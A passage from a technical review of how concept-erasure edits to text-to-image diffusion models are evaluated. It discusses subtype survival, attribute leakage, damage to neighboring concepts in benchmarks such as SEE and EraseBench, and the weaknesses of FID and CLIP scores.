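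Saha and colleagues applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt from each model, or 20,224 images, using the same seeds before and after editing. CLIP classified the images using the concepts as labels. Three vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2) also answered questions of the form "Is there a [concept] in the image?" If the concept is a small red wooden car, the correct answer for an image of a large blue car is no, even though it shows a car.

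SEE doesn't test synonyms, indirect descriptions or changes of artistic style, so it covers only some of the steps. Its averages also depend heavily on unusual prompts. Three quarters of the 64 prompts for each object specify a material, as in "wooden banana" and "metallic giraffe". The plain name is only one of the 64, so an edit could work perfectly on the prompt "car" and still have poor target accuracy.

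### Results for the target and its neighbors

The table gives the scores from CLIP as percentages. The last column comes from a separate test of attribute leakage, in which lower is better.

| Method | Target accuracy | Preserve accuracy | Attribute on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
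| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

Every method removed most of the targets, but 23% to 34% of the erase-set images still showed them. Target accuracy rose with the number of attributes added to the prompt and with the prompt's distance from the target in CLIP's text space. In one example, all the methods removed "a bird" but still drew a red bird.

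The spread formula for closed-form edits predicts this pattern, because "red" makes the vector for "car" less similar to the one the edit used.

The loss on the preserve set was also large. Even with UCE, which preserved the most, the judge did not find the requested concept in about a third of the images, compared with 8% for the unedited model. Concepts similar to the target were damaged most. Removing "cup" with the four methods reported reduced accuracy for cups from 92% to about 10% or less, but it also reduced accuracy for wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. After "blue couch" was erased, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

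All four judges gave scores within about three percentage points of each other for each method, so the results are not an artifact of CLIP. Four of the methods also scored within about a point of these values on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, even though those models use different text encoders.

Comparing individual objects requires more caution. Saha and colleagues list forks, beds and toasters as the easiest objects to erase and cars, couches and teddy bears as the hardest. After erasure with UCE, target accuracy was 9.5% for forks and 34.5% for cars. But the unedited model's accuracy was only 37% for forks and 95% for cars. The edit left about 25% of the original accuracy for forks and 36% for cars, so much of the apparent difference existed before editing.

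### Survival through subtypes

In SEE, Saha and colleagues erased broad categories by name, then prompted the model with members of each category and variants of those members, such as "car" and "red car" after erasing "vehicle". They used CLIP to classify each image by category.

| Erased category | Unedited (%) | Range over six methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6–95.4 |
| Outdoor | 91.0 | 88.9–93.3 |
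| Animal | 92.6 | 89.7–94.8 |
| Accessory | 91.7 | 75.4–81.6 |
| Sports | 88.3 | 81.0–84.8 |
| Kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9–66.1 |
| Food | 94.3 | 87.9–93.8 |
| Furniture | 97.0 | 89.4–97.0 |
| Electronic | 86.0 | 78.6–81.2 |
| Appliance | 91.0 | 87.8–91.0 |
| Indoor | 86.0 | 57.4–62.2 |

For seven of the 11 categories, accuracy stayed above 80% with every method. (Saha and colleagues count eight in their text, but their results show seven.) For vehicles and animals, accuracy was almost the same as the unedited model's. So an edit to "vehicle" changed how the model responded to that word but barely reduced its ability to draw cars, buses and bicycles.

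Accuracy fell more for kitchen and indoor items, by about 24 to 36 points. Damaged images can also lower the score, so the larger drop does not necessarily mean that the edits generalized better. Asking about the individual objects would distinguish successful removal from damage.

### Attribute leakage

Attribute leakage occurs when an attribute of the edited concept appears on another object. Saha and colleagues measured it using prompts with two objects. For example, after erasing "couch", they used the prompt "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" and checked for a blue couch, which should be gone, and for a blue potted plant, which would indicate leakage.

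The unedited model gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of images, as measured by CLIP. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52% with UCE to 61% with SPM. Saha and colleagues describe the increase as 17% to 26%, but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about half with UCE and three quarters with SPM.

They also conclude that size leaks most. For the four methods broken down by type of attribute, leakage after editing was highest for size, at 67% to 76%, but size also had the highest baseline, at 55%. Color increased most from its baseline with three of the four methods, rising from 20% to between 46% and 50%. This was an increase of 25 to 30 points, compared with 11 to 21 for size.

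Size is also difficult to judge. In an example with a large couch and a donut, the rate for "large donut" rose from 32% to between 74% and 83% after edits meant to erase the couch. Without the couch, the donut may fill more of the picture, and a judge could then call it large even though the model has not transferred the attribute from the couch.

Part of the increase in color leakage may also come from the missing couch. The word "blue" remains in the prompt after the couch has gone, and the vectors for "potted plant" include some information from "blue" because they come later in the prompt. An evaluator can reverse the order, as in "a potted plant and a blue couch", so that the plant's vectors contain nothing from "blue". The evaluator can also generate images for "a blue object and a potted plant" with the unedited model to measure how often the plant turns blue when the prompt names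 no couch.

SEE measures leakage only after erasure. For an edit that makes dogs green, an equivalent test would prompt the edited model with "a dog next to a white horse" and measure the share of horses that turn green. The oracle is the unedited model given "a green dog next to a white horse". If that model also draws green horses, part of the problem comes from how it handles two colors in one prompt.

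Erasure can also damage compositions unrelated to the target. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used general benchmarks for composed scenes to test Stable Diffusion 1.4 after different methods had removed nudity from it. Models edited with strong erasure methods often became much worse at matching attributes to objects, placing objects in relation to each other and counting. Methods that preserved these abilities often failed to erase nudity reliably. A test of composed scenes should therefore include some that don't mention the edited concept.

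### Concentrated and dispersed attention

Saha and colleagues also examined the attention maps, which show how much weight each word receives at each position in the image. In an unedited model, the attention for "couch" concentrates where the couch appears, but spreads across the image if the model fails to draw one.

After erasure, the pattern reversed. Attention for the word "couch" was scattered over irrelevant regions such as the background when the couch still appeared, but remained concentrated when the couch was gone. Across the six methods, attention was more widely spread where target accuracy was higher, which means erasure was worse. RECE had both low target accuracy and low spread.

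When the couch still appears after an edit, it may come from other tokens that still carry information about it, while the edited word no longer matches any particular region. A successful edit may instead give the word a new key that matches whatever replaces the couch. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a correlation over six methods cannot establish it.

The maps have also shown how an attribute can leak. After an edit to "bench", attention for "wooden" moved from the bench to a bird in the same scene, and the model drew a wooden bird. Attention maps are therefore useful for investigating a failure already visible in the images, but they are less suitable as a score. An edit to W_K directly changes the attention weights whether or not the picture improves, while an edit to W_V alone can change the picture without changing the weights at that layer for the same input.

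### Cross-attention edits and wider retraining

Only some of the methods in Saha and colleagues' study are closed-form, although they describe the study as limited to such methods. UCE and RECE calculate new cross-attention weights with a formula. MACE also works on cross-attention, but Saha and colleagues list it as closed-form while Li and colleagues describe it as repeated optimization. SPM trains small adapters, ESD fine-tunes the denoising network, and AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts.

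ESD does not fall neatly on one side, because it has a version that trains only cross-attention and another that trains the remaining layers. If we nevertheless group it with the trained methods, the averages from CLIP are:

| Group | Target accuracy | Preserve accuracy | Attribute on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, RECE, MACE | 27.3 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| SPM, ESD, AdvUnlearn | 30.6 | 54.0 | 60.7 |

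The cross-attention methods did slightly better on all three measures, so these results provide no evidence that retraining more of the model makes an edit generalize better or leak less. They also do not show that the choice of weights caused the difference, because each method ran at its own default strength and results vary widely within a group. UCE and MACE, both cross-attention methods, differ by 11 points in preserve accuracy, nearly twice the gap between the groups.

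The six methods SEE tested do not include LocoEdit, which edits two located layers, or ReFACT, which edits one text-encoder matrix. SEE's percentages therefore do not apply directly to those edits, but they show which failures to look for.

### Is a surviving red car a failure?

SEE always counts it as a failure if the model still draws a red car after an edit to "car". This is hard to dispute if the aim is to stop the model from drawing cars. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, likewise argues that after "dog" is erased, the prompt "dog in Van Gogh style" should not produce a dog. However, its guarantee assumes that the model represents the concepts separately, and the damage to wine glasses after an edit to cups suggests that this assumption often fails.

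The correct output depends on the aim of the edit. If an edit makes cars blue by default, "a red car" should still produce a red car, because the user specified the color. "A small car" should produce a blue one, since size does not conflict with the new default. If the edit targets only "red car", other cars and red buses should stay unchanged.

Broad categories are more open to dispute. A car is clearly a vehicle, so if a model still generates cars after an edit to erase "vehicle", that is good evidence that the edit changed only the word. But SEE's "furniture" category includes toilets and potted plants, and its "indoor" category includes teddy bears and toothbrushes, which few people would expect a model to stop generating after an edit to erase "indoor".

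Developers who want an edit to cover subtypes can include them in the edit. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) groups related concepts under a shared parent and erases each group together. Saha and colleagues erased an object and all 63 of its variants, and found that erasing them one at a time removed the object more effectively than erasing them all at once. After simultaneous erasure, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. But the comparison covers only target accuracy, and a long series of edits could do more harm to neighboring concepts. Because the edit uses every SEE prompt for the object, none are left to test generality.

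### Results on newer models

By 2026, erasure researchers had begun to treat paraphrases as a standard part of testing. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) lists them beside direct prompts and neighboring concepts, and argues that success on direct prompts alone is not enough. Tests on newer image models have been narrower than SEE:

- *GrOCE* (2025) reports a good balance between erasure and preservation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell, using 80 template prompts about Snoopy, Mickey, Spongebob and Pikachu. Templates built around a character's name mainly test the first step of the ladder.
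- *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) adapts UCE, ESD and MACE to FLUX.1-dev. For objects and styles, it uses classifiers to measure accuracy on erased and retained concepts, which does not show whether a color has moved to the wrong object.
- *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) also includes FLUX. It scores objects with a classifier and styles with CLIP similarity, from ten images per prompt.

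Even a more varied set of prompts can be biased by how the prompts are selected. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3 with 200 prompts per concept, written with ChatGPT. The researchers kept a prompt only if unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the concept in all five trial images. This filter ensures a high baseline for that model but favors obvious wordings. A prompt that produces the concept 80% of the time would pass only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so the filter discards many of the indirect prompts most likely to reveal that an edit affects only a particular phrase. The filter also provides no baseline for Stable Diffusion 3, which may respond differently to the same prompts.

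The choice of prompts can change the conclusion even on an old model. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) measured how often nudity survived erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4 under two prompt sets. With SLD, which steers the model during generation without changing its weights, the rate was 14.1% on one set and 85.5% on the other. With RECE, it was 1.4% on both. The paper calls weight edits stable across prompt sets, but the rates for ESD, one such edit, were 1.9% and 9.8%. That gap is much smaller than SLD's in percentage points, but the higher rate is still about five times the lower one.

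## Testing neighboring concepts

An edit that generalizes well may also spread to concepts it should leave alone. If a model no longer draws a cat for "a kitten", an evaluator should check whether it can still draw a lynx. The result depends heavily on which neighbors the evaluator tests, because concepts can be close in several ways.

| Closeness | Edited concept and neighbor | Where to find candidates |
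|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Ukulele, acoustic guitar | Siblings in a concept hierarchy |
| Looks | Gun, umbrella | Nearest images according to an image encoder |
| Shared words | "Ice cream", "a bucket of ice" | Captions that contain a word from the source prompt |
| Co-occurrence | Lock, key | Objects that often appear in the same captions |

These kinds often overlap. A lynx, for example, resembles a cat in both meaning and looks. But an edit can affect one kind of neighbor and spare another. Li and colleagues found this when they tested TICoE, their method for erasing a concept using varied prompts and reference images. Before any edit, CLIP recognized the umbrella in 96% of umbrella images. The rate was 94% after UCE erased "gun" using text alone, but 56% after Co-Erasing, an older method that also trains on pictures of guns. Umbrellas have little to do with guns in meaning, so testing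 only other weapons would have missed this damage. But people hold both by a handle, and Li and colleagues argue that image guidance can suppress unrelated objects with a similar shape, pose or context.

An edit can affect a concept that shares a word with its target, even if the two differ in meaning and looks. EmbEdit's change to "ice cream" reddened a bucket of ice but could not have affected "sorbet", which shares no word with it. Each kind of neighbor therefore needs its own negatives and score. If an evaluator pools 40 sibling prompts with five shared-word prompts, failing all five lowers the pooled score by only 11 percentage points.

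### What a short, mixed list can show

After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style with DiffQuickFix, CLIP scores stayed essentially unchanged for nine other concepts, including Monet and R2D2. This is good evidence against general damage, since a badly damaged model would also draw R2D2 less well. It is much weaker evidence that the edit spared other painters' styles, because Monet is the only close stylistic neighbor among the nine. Basu and colleagues also pool the scores for each edit, so a drop from 0.30 to 0.24 for Monet alone would lower the pooled score by less than 0.01.

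The scores measure how well the images match full captions, so they reflect the scene as well as the style. A stronger test would use several Post-Impressionists and score scene and style separately.

### Professions and faces

TIME's profession edits also shifted the gender ratio of other professions, most of all those with the same stereotype. For example, the edit for software developers also raised the share of women in images of CEOs.

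A picture of a female CEO is a correct response to "a CEO", so the evaluator needs many images to compare the share of women before and after the edit. If 20% of the images for a neighboring profession show women, the standard error with 40 images is about 6 points, so a shift of 10 points could easily be chance. With 400 images, the standard error is 2 points.

When a prompt stated a gender, the model still mostly generated that gender, so the edits had changed its default far more than its ability to follow an explicit request. Even so, after edits toward women, the error rate for "a male [profession]" nearly doubled, from 6% to 11.6%.

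Sometimes a concept that an edit should leave unchanged is in the same image as the edited attribute. When ReFACT added glasses to a celebrity, for example, the person's identity sometimes changed. Testing other celebrities would not have revealed this, since their faces might all have been unaffected. For an edit to one feature, the evaluator should list what must stay the same (the person's identity, age and hair, for example) and check each item separately.

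### EraseBench and its four relations

*Erasing More Than Intended?* introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts that groups neighbors by their relation to the erased concept:

- **Visually similar objects:** after "cat" is gone, can the model still draw a tiger, cheetah, lynx or panther?
- **Similar artists:** Cézanne and Émile Bernard are the neighbors of Van Gogh.
- **Subset and superset:** the neighbors of "goldfish" include the guppy and the clownfish.
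- **Binomial pairs:** these are things that people often name together, such as sun and moon or lock and key.

A language model proposed paraphrases and neighbors for each main concept, and people removed those that existing image models could not draw well. Another language model wrote more than ten prompts per concept, ranging from "a tiger" to detailed scenes. The researchers generated ten images for each prompt.

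The group names are not always accurate. Goldfish and guppies, for example, are siblings, since neither is a kind of the other. The published list also includes violin as a neighbor of emerald, presumably by mistake. This pair makes preservation look better than it is, because an edit to "emerald" is unlikely to affect violins.

EraseBench applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Four of them (ESD, UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn) also appear in SEE. The fifth, Receler, adds small trained layers after each cross-attention layer to remove the target from that layer's output. The table shows how often CLIP recognized the requested neighbor, which EraseBench calls sensitivity. The last column shows how often CLIP still recognized the erased object. All values are percentages.

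| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Binomial pairs | Erased object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 | 15.6 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 | 24.5 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 | 8.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 | 8.7 |

With every method, accuracy fell further for similar artists than for similar objects or binomial pairs. With Receler, it fell 46 points for artists and 20 for objects. Accuracy for the subset-superset group also fell sharply with the three methods that erased most strongly, from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler.

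UCE preserved neighbors best, but it left the erased object recognizable in 42% of images and its paraphrases in 68%, so some of its advantage may come from a weaker edit.

### Differences between single neighbors

The averages conceal large differences between individual neighbors. These are also CLIP accuracies in percent:

| Erased | Tested | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
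|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Tiger | 100 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 86 | 99 |
| Cat | Lynx | 94 | 75 | 69 | 12 | 69 | 74 |
| Cat | Panther | 84 | 42 | 68 | 15 | 45 | 77 |
| Cat | Hot-air balloon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Goat | Sheep | 99 | 69 | 37 | 28 | 74 | 95 |
| Goat | Ibex | 46 | 31 | 40 | 45 | 33 | 14 |
| Goat | Bighorn sheep | 99 | 80 | 96 | 56 | 78 | 88 |
| Goldfish | Guppy | 65 | 32 | 39 | 15 | 24 | 26 |
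| Goldfish | Clownfish | 100 | 97 | 100 | 19 | 96 | 95 |
| Ukulele | Acoustic guitar | 96 | 43 | 78 | 21 | 47 | 33 |
| Lock | Key | 98 | 59 | 83 | 30 | 50 | 72 |

Even with Receler, which nearly eliminated the model's ability to draw a lynx, hot-air balloons stayed at 100%. Testing only unrelated objects would not have revealed a problem with any of these edits to "cat".

The worst-affected neighbor also depends on the method. After UCE erased "goat", accuracy fell from 99% to 37% for sheep but only to 96% for bighorn sheep. AdvUnlearn barely changed accuracy for sheep but reduced it from 46% to 14% for ibex. An evaluator who picked one neighbor in advance could make either method look better.

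UCE's collapse on sheep barely shows in its average for similar objects, which fell by only 2.3 points. The ten object edits have four neighbors each, so if all 40 count equally, a 62-point drop in one lowers the mean by less than 2 points. A combined score doesn't solve this problem. EraseBench takes the harmonic mean of three rates (removal of the target, removal of its paraphrases and preservation of neighbors), and Receler scores highest for objects, at 77.6%.

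Some of the accuracies also depend on how the judge labels images. After ESD, UCE and MACE had erased "seal", CLIP classified 67% to 74% of images as seals, up from 53% before the edit. It seems unlikely that all three methods made the model better at generating seals. The labels may have included close alternatives such as "harbor seal" and "sea lion", and CLIP could then have assigned many good pictures of seals to those. When neighbors have overlapping names, a direct question about each image ("Is there a seal?") is a useful second check.

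### Neighbors that are recognizable but distorted

A tiger can remain recognizable even if an edit misplaces its legs. To detect such damage, EraseBench uses RAHF, a model trained on human feedback about generated images. Its artifact score is higher when an image has fewer visible defects. For the four edits with published scores (cat, goat, lock and goldfish), UCE lowered this score by 6 to 15 points, although it hardly affected recognition of similar objects on average.

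Eleven participants also compared 50 pairs of neighbor images, one from the unedited model and one from a UCE-edited model, in random left-right order. They preferred the unedited model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. They preferred them for matching the text as well, but by a much smaller margin over the neutral answer.

A question-answering score averaged over the whole prompt can hide a missing neighboring concept. After MACE erased "cat", a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced an image with no tiger, although parts of the scene were still correct. EraseBench's question-answering metric, Gecko, counts those parts toward the score. Over all prompts for concepts that should have survived, Gecko scores fell by 3.4 points with UCE, 9.0 with AdvUnlearn and 9.8 with MACE.

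The methods ranked differently on just the questions about whether a visually similar object was present. Scores on these questions fell from 89.0% to 83.1% with AdvUnlearn, 80.3% with UCE and 67.1% with MACE. Evaluations should therefore score the presence of similar objects separately from the rest of the scene.

### Entanglement and protected neighbors

*Erasing More Than Intended?* calls the damage to related concepts "concept entanglement". The term is convenient, but the paper infers entanglement from the damage itself, so the term does not yet explain why "sheep" was damaged more than "bighorn sheep". An explanation would need a measure of how close the concepts are, taken before the edit, that predicts the damage.

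Zhang and colleagues edited ten targets using different types of replacement concept, and measured how much CLIP's response to other concepts fell. When they grouped those concepts by semantic distance, most of the loss was in the nearest groups. The average loss was about 6 to 10 times as large for close neighbors as for random concepts, depending on the type of replacement.

Specifying which neighboring concepts to preserve reduces the damage to them but also weakens the edit. In the EraseBench experiments, adding tigers and panthers to the list of protected concepts for an edit that erases "cat" improved images of cats' neighbors, though not to their original quality. Protecting houses, elephants and boats did not prevent the distortions. Adding more close neighbors to the list gradually brought cats back. The invented "wolf" example for the closed-form edit had the same trade-off.

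Erasing the target's paraphrases along with the target may be a partial alternative. For visually similar objects, the average artifact score was 71.9 when the edit covered only the target, 78.3 when it also covered paraphrases, and 71.4 when it also covered unrelated concepts instead.

### Does protection extend beyond the protected list?

Zhang and colleagues' method, SELECT, draws both the replacement and the protected concepts from the target's siblings. It discards siblings that share too many of the target's typical associations, then chooses as the replacement the one that fits most naturally into the target's prompts. When the target is "cat", the replacement is "dog", and the protected neighbors are raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf.

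SELECT was tested on nine objects with SPEED, a closed-form erasure method, and compared with two fixed replacements. The values are average CLIP accuracies in percent.

| Replacement | Target | Synonyms | Close neighbors | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 45.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| "Ground" | 35.6 | 44.1 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| SELECT | 0.5 | 7.6 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

SELECT mainly improves removal of the target. Its advantage on close neighbors is only about one point, but that is still a good result because stronger erasure usually damages neighbors more.

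The comparison favors SELECT because it protected close neighbors during the edit, while the fixed replacements were paired with random protected concepts, such as a piano and a toaster for the cat edit. The neighbors used for scoring may also include the ones that SELECT protected. SELECT's higher score on random concepts is better evidence of a gain beyond the protected list, but the edit was unlikely to damage those concepts anyway.

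Results for individual objects are also mixed. All three replacements removed pigs almost completely, so they can be compared at similar edit strength. Accuracy on close neighbors of pigs was 85.6% with SELECT and 87.6% with empty text.

In the celebrity tests, SELECT and the fixed replacement ("a person") used the same 100 protected names, which isolates the effect of the replacement. SELECT erased its targets more thoroughly, but choosing a better replacement did not by itself improve preservation. Recognition of the protected celebrities was slightly lower with SELECT than with the fixed replacement, at 88.7% versus 89.3% under SPEED and 76.9% versus 79.0% under MACE.

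An evaluator can test whether protection extends beyond the concepts a method explicitly protects by splitting the neighbors into two groups before editing. For "cat", the edit could protect lions and tigers, and the evaluator could also score lynxes and cheetahs. If only the lions and tigers improve, the protection is limited to the concepts on the method's list.

TICoE comes closer to such a test because it does not train on a list of neighbors to preserve. Li and colleagues measure Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation (MCP), which uses CLIP to check whether the model still generates concepts similar in shape or context to the erased one. They scored phones, cameras and umbrellas after erasing "gun", and dolphins, whales and goldfish after erasing "tench", a freshwater fish. With TICoE, all six scores stayed within 2.5 points of the unedited model's. Goldfish, for example, fell from 98%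 to 96% with TICoE and to 60% with UCE.

Judging from the percentages, each score probably comes from roughly 45 to 65 images, so TICoE's losses amount to about one image per neighbor. Samples this small are enough to distinguish 96% from 60%, but not to rank methods that differ by 2 points. One of the published example prompts for cameras describes a fashion portrait with no camera, which is another reason to report the unedited model's score.

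Li and colleagues also used MCP to compare settings, so the camera result is not fully independent. The settings they adopted scored 92.1%, which matches the final score for cameras. Halving the weight of the reference-image features reduced the score to 71.4%. If they chose the settings based on this comparison, the other five neighbors are better evidence than the camera, although they cover only two edits.

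Li and colleagues also gave the competing methods the same varied prompts that TICoE uses. UCE then removed guns more reliably, but its MCP score, apparently for cameras, fell from 87% to 40%. The wordings that help an edit generalize can also make it affect more neighboring concepts, so an evaluator should repeat the neighbor tests whenever those wordings change.

### Ranking neighbors and reporting the worst

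An evaluator can use similarity to choose neighbors and to interpret the damage:

1. Collect at least ten candidates for each kind of closeness before looking at any edited images. Put concepts that the edit protects on a separate list.
2. Measure each candidate's similarity to the edited concept in the unedited model. For text, compare the vectors that enter the edited layer, since a closed-form edit spreads through those. For looks, compare average image vectors from an encoder such as DINOv3.
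3. Generate images of each candidate before and after the edit, using the same seeds, and record both accuracies. Check for distortion separately.
4. Plot the drop in accuracy against text similarity, then make a second plot against visual similarity. Mark the protected concepts.
5. Report the mean drop and the worst neighbor for each kind of closeness. Name the worst neighbor and give its accuracy before and after the edit.

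If the drop rises steadily with similarity, the edit is probably spreading through the representation on that axis. A large drop for a concept with low text similarity but high visual similarity suggests a problem like the umbrella's. Similar drops at every distance suggest general damage. The plot can also show where the damage ends, which helps the evaluator decide whether the list includes enough close neighbors.

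Mean accuracy across neighboring concepts can hide a severe failure on one of them, so evaluations should also report the accuracy of the worst neighbor. Suppose the unedited model draws each of ten neighbors correctly in 95% of images. After an edit, nine stay at 95% and one falls to 20%, which gives a mean of (9 × 95 + 20)/10, or 87.5%. A different edit that lowers all ten to 87.5% has the same mean, but it causes occasional errors in every neighbor, while the first edit almost removes one concept. The median doesn't reveal the first edit's failure either, because it stays at 95%.

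The mean also depends on how many easy neighbors the list contains. Adding 20 more concepts that stay at 95% raises the mean from 87.5% to 92.5%, even though the model is unchanged and the worst neighbor is still at 20%.

The worst score is biased downward, because the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by chance. If the true accuracy is 90% for all ten neighbors and the evaluator generates 50 images of each, the lowest score will be about 83% or 84% on average. With more neighbors, it will be even lower. The evaluator should therefore generate new images of the worst neighbor, using new seeds on both the edited and unedited models, and report that result as well. The new images will still show a fall from 95% to 20%, but they may not show a fall from 95% to 84%.

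## Testing image quality and unrelated prompts

An edit to "dog" can also harm pictures that have nothing to do with dogs. Pictures of kitchens may lose detail, or the model may start drawing the same few layouts for every prompt. To check for general damage, researchers usually generate images for thousands of ordinary photo captions and compute two overall scores, FID and the average CLIP score. These scores reliably detect a collapsed model, but they can miss damage that affects only a few prompts.

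### How FID compares two sets of images

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, without matching individual images. The evaluator runs every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, and saves 2,048 numbers, called features, from a layer near the end. Each set then has a mean, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) gives the formula, here with 1 for the real images and 2 for the generated ones:

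FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. FID is therefore zero when the two sets have the same averages and spread, regardless of what the individual images show.

FID also doesn't depend on the captions. If a model drew good kitchens for the dog captions and good dogs for the kitchen captions, its FID would not change. So researchers also report the CLIP score to check whether the images match their captions.

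### TIME's scores on MS-COCO captions

To test TIME, Orgad and colleagues drew 30,000 captions at random from MS-COCO. They divided the captions among the 104 edited models, giving 289 to each model except one, which got 233. Running every caption through every model would have required generating more than three million images. They pooled the images and computed one FID, against the MS-COCO validation photographs, and one CLIP score.

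Two other groups have published the same scores for TIME. The table shows each score before and after editing, with specificity in percent for comparison.

| Test | FID | CLIP score | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 12.67 → 12.10 | 31.24 → 30.88 | 90.1 → 68.3 |
| Arad and colleagues, RoAD edits | 12.67 → 17.56 | 26.50 → 26.42 | 99.4 → 75.4 |
| He and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.13 → 40.46 | 31.17 → 31.19 | 88.6 → 66.5 |
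| He and colleagues, Stable Diffusion XL | 37.65 → 37.97 | 31.66 → 31.66 | 94.2 → 79.4 |

In the first row, FID improved slightly even though specificity fell by 22 points. He et al. found a similar loss of specificity on the same model, but their FID got slightly worse. We can therefore infer very little from the direction of such a small change.

Their own method, EmbEdit, is a useful check because it affects only captions that contain the edited word. Yet its FID rose by 0.58 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fell by 0.39 on XL, both larger changes than TIME's.

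FID is more informative when it changes a lot, as it did after the RoAD edits that left some of TIME's images incoherent. In that test, by Arad and colleagues, the CLIP score fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.38 after TIME's edits on TIMED. The RoAD edits would have seemed less damaging from the CLIP score alone.

When He and colleagues applied 77 TIME edits to one model in sequence, it produced nothing but noise. FID reached 243 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 308 on XL, where the CLIP score also dropped to 21.5. (On 1.4, the published CLIP scores for TIME and EmbEdit appear to be swapped.)

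### Why overall scores hide local damage

If 1% of MS-COCO captions mentioned a close neighbor of the edited concept, each of Orgad and colleagues' models would receive about three such captions. If the edits spoiled 22% of the images generated from these captions, in line with the fall in specificity, about 65 of the 30,000 pooled images would be damaged, or 0.2%. Even a completely ruined model would contribute less than 1% of the pooled images.

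FID can also improve because of damage. Let δ be the difference between the generated and real means before the edit, and suppose the edit shifts the features of a share p of the images by v on average. The first term of FID becomes

|δ + pv|² = |δ|² + 2p(δ·v) + p²|v|²

The middle term is negative if the shift points toward the real photographs' average. For example, suppose there is only one feature, and its mean is 0 for real photographs and 3 for the unedited model's images. This difference contributes 9 to FID. If an edit shifts the feature by −5 in 10% of the images, the model's mean falls to 2.5 and the contribution falls to 6.25. As long as the spread hardly changed, FID would improve even if those images got worse.

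Some general captions are also related to the edit. After a green-dog edit, the correct image for "a dog on a sofa" has a green dog, so it looks less like the real photographs and may match the caption less well. Both scores would then get worse even though the edit succeeded. An evaluator should score the captions that mention the edited concept separately from the rest.

CLIP scores can be averaged separately for each edit instead of pooled. With 289 images per model, Orgad and colleagues' design provides 104 such averages, and the lowest ones would show which edits to inspect. If scores vary by about 3 points from image to image, each average has a standard error of about 0.18, small enough to detect a one-point loss. Computing FID separately for each edit would need many more images.

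### FID's known faults

Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in 2017 and showed that it got worse as they distorted images more, in agreement with human judgment. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) recounts this and quotes their advice to use more than 2,048 samples. Later work has found faults in the sample sizes, features and statistics, and *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) brings these criticisms together.

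Computing FID from too few images biases it, because FID requires estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries. This is probably the main reason unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 12.67 on 30,000 captions but 40.13 in He and colleagues' test with 3,000. According to *TRIG* (2026), Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020 that the bias also depends on the model, so using the same number of images for every model doesn't fully solve the problem.

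The Inception features reflect the network's training on ImageNet categories. According to *BRICS* (2023), FID can improve substantially without better images if the changes happen to match those categories. Resizing or compressing the images can also alter the score, so the evaluator must process images from the edited and unedited models identically.

The formula uses only means and covariances, so it treats the features as if they followed a normal distribution. Jayasumana and colleagues demonstrate the problem in two dimensions. They compare a round normal distribution, with variance σ² in each direction, to four equally likely clusters at (a, 0), (0, a), (−a, 0) and (0, −a), each with variance τ² in each direction. The clusters' combined variance in each direction is τ² + a²/2. If σ² is 1, a is 1.4 and τ² is 0.02, the two distributions have the same mean and covariance, so the distance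 is zero even though their shapes are very different.

FID also does not reliably match human judgments. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), CogView2 had the best FID score, but human raters placed it third for fidelity and preferred Stable Diffusion. Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID scores conflicted with human ratings, varied with sample size and did not reflect how distorted an image was or how it gradually improved during generation.

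### Replacements in recent studies

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD as a replacement. It uses CLIP's image vectors instead of Inception features and compares the two sets by the similarity of their members:

CMMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

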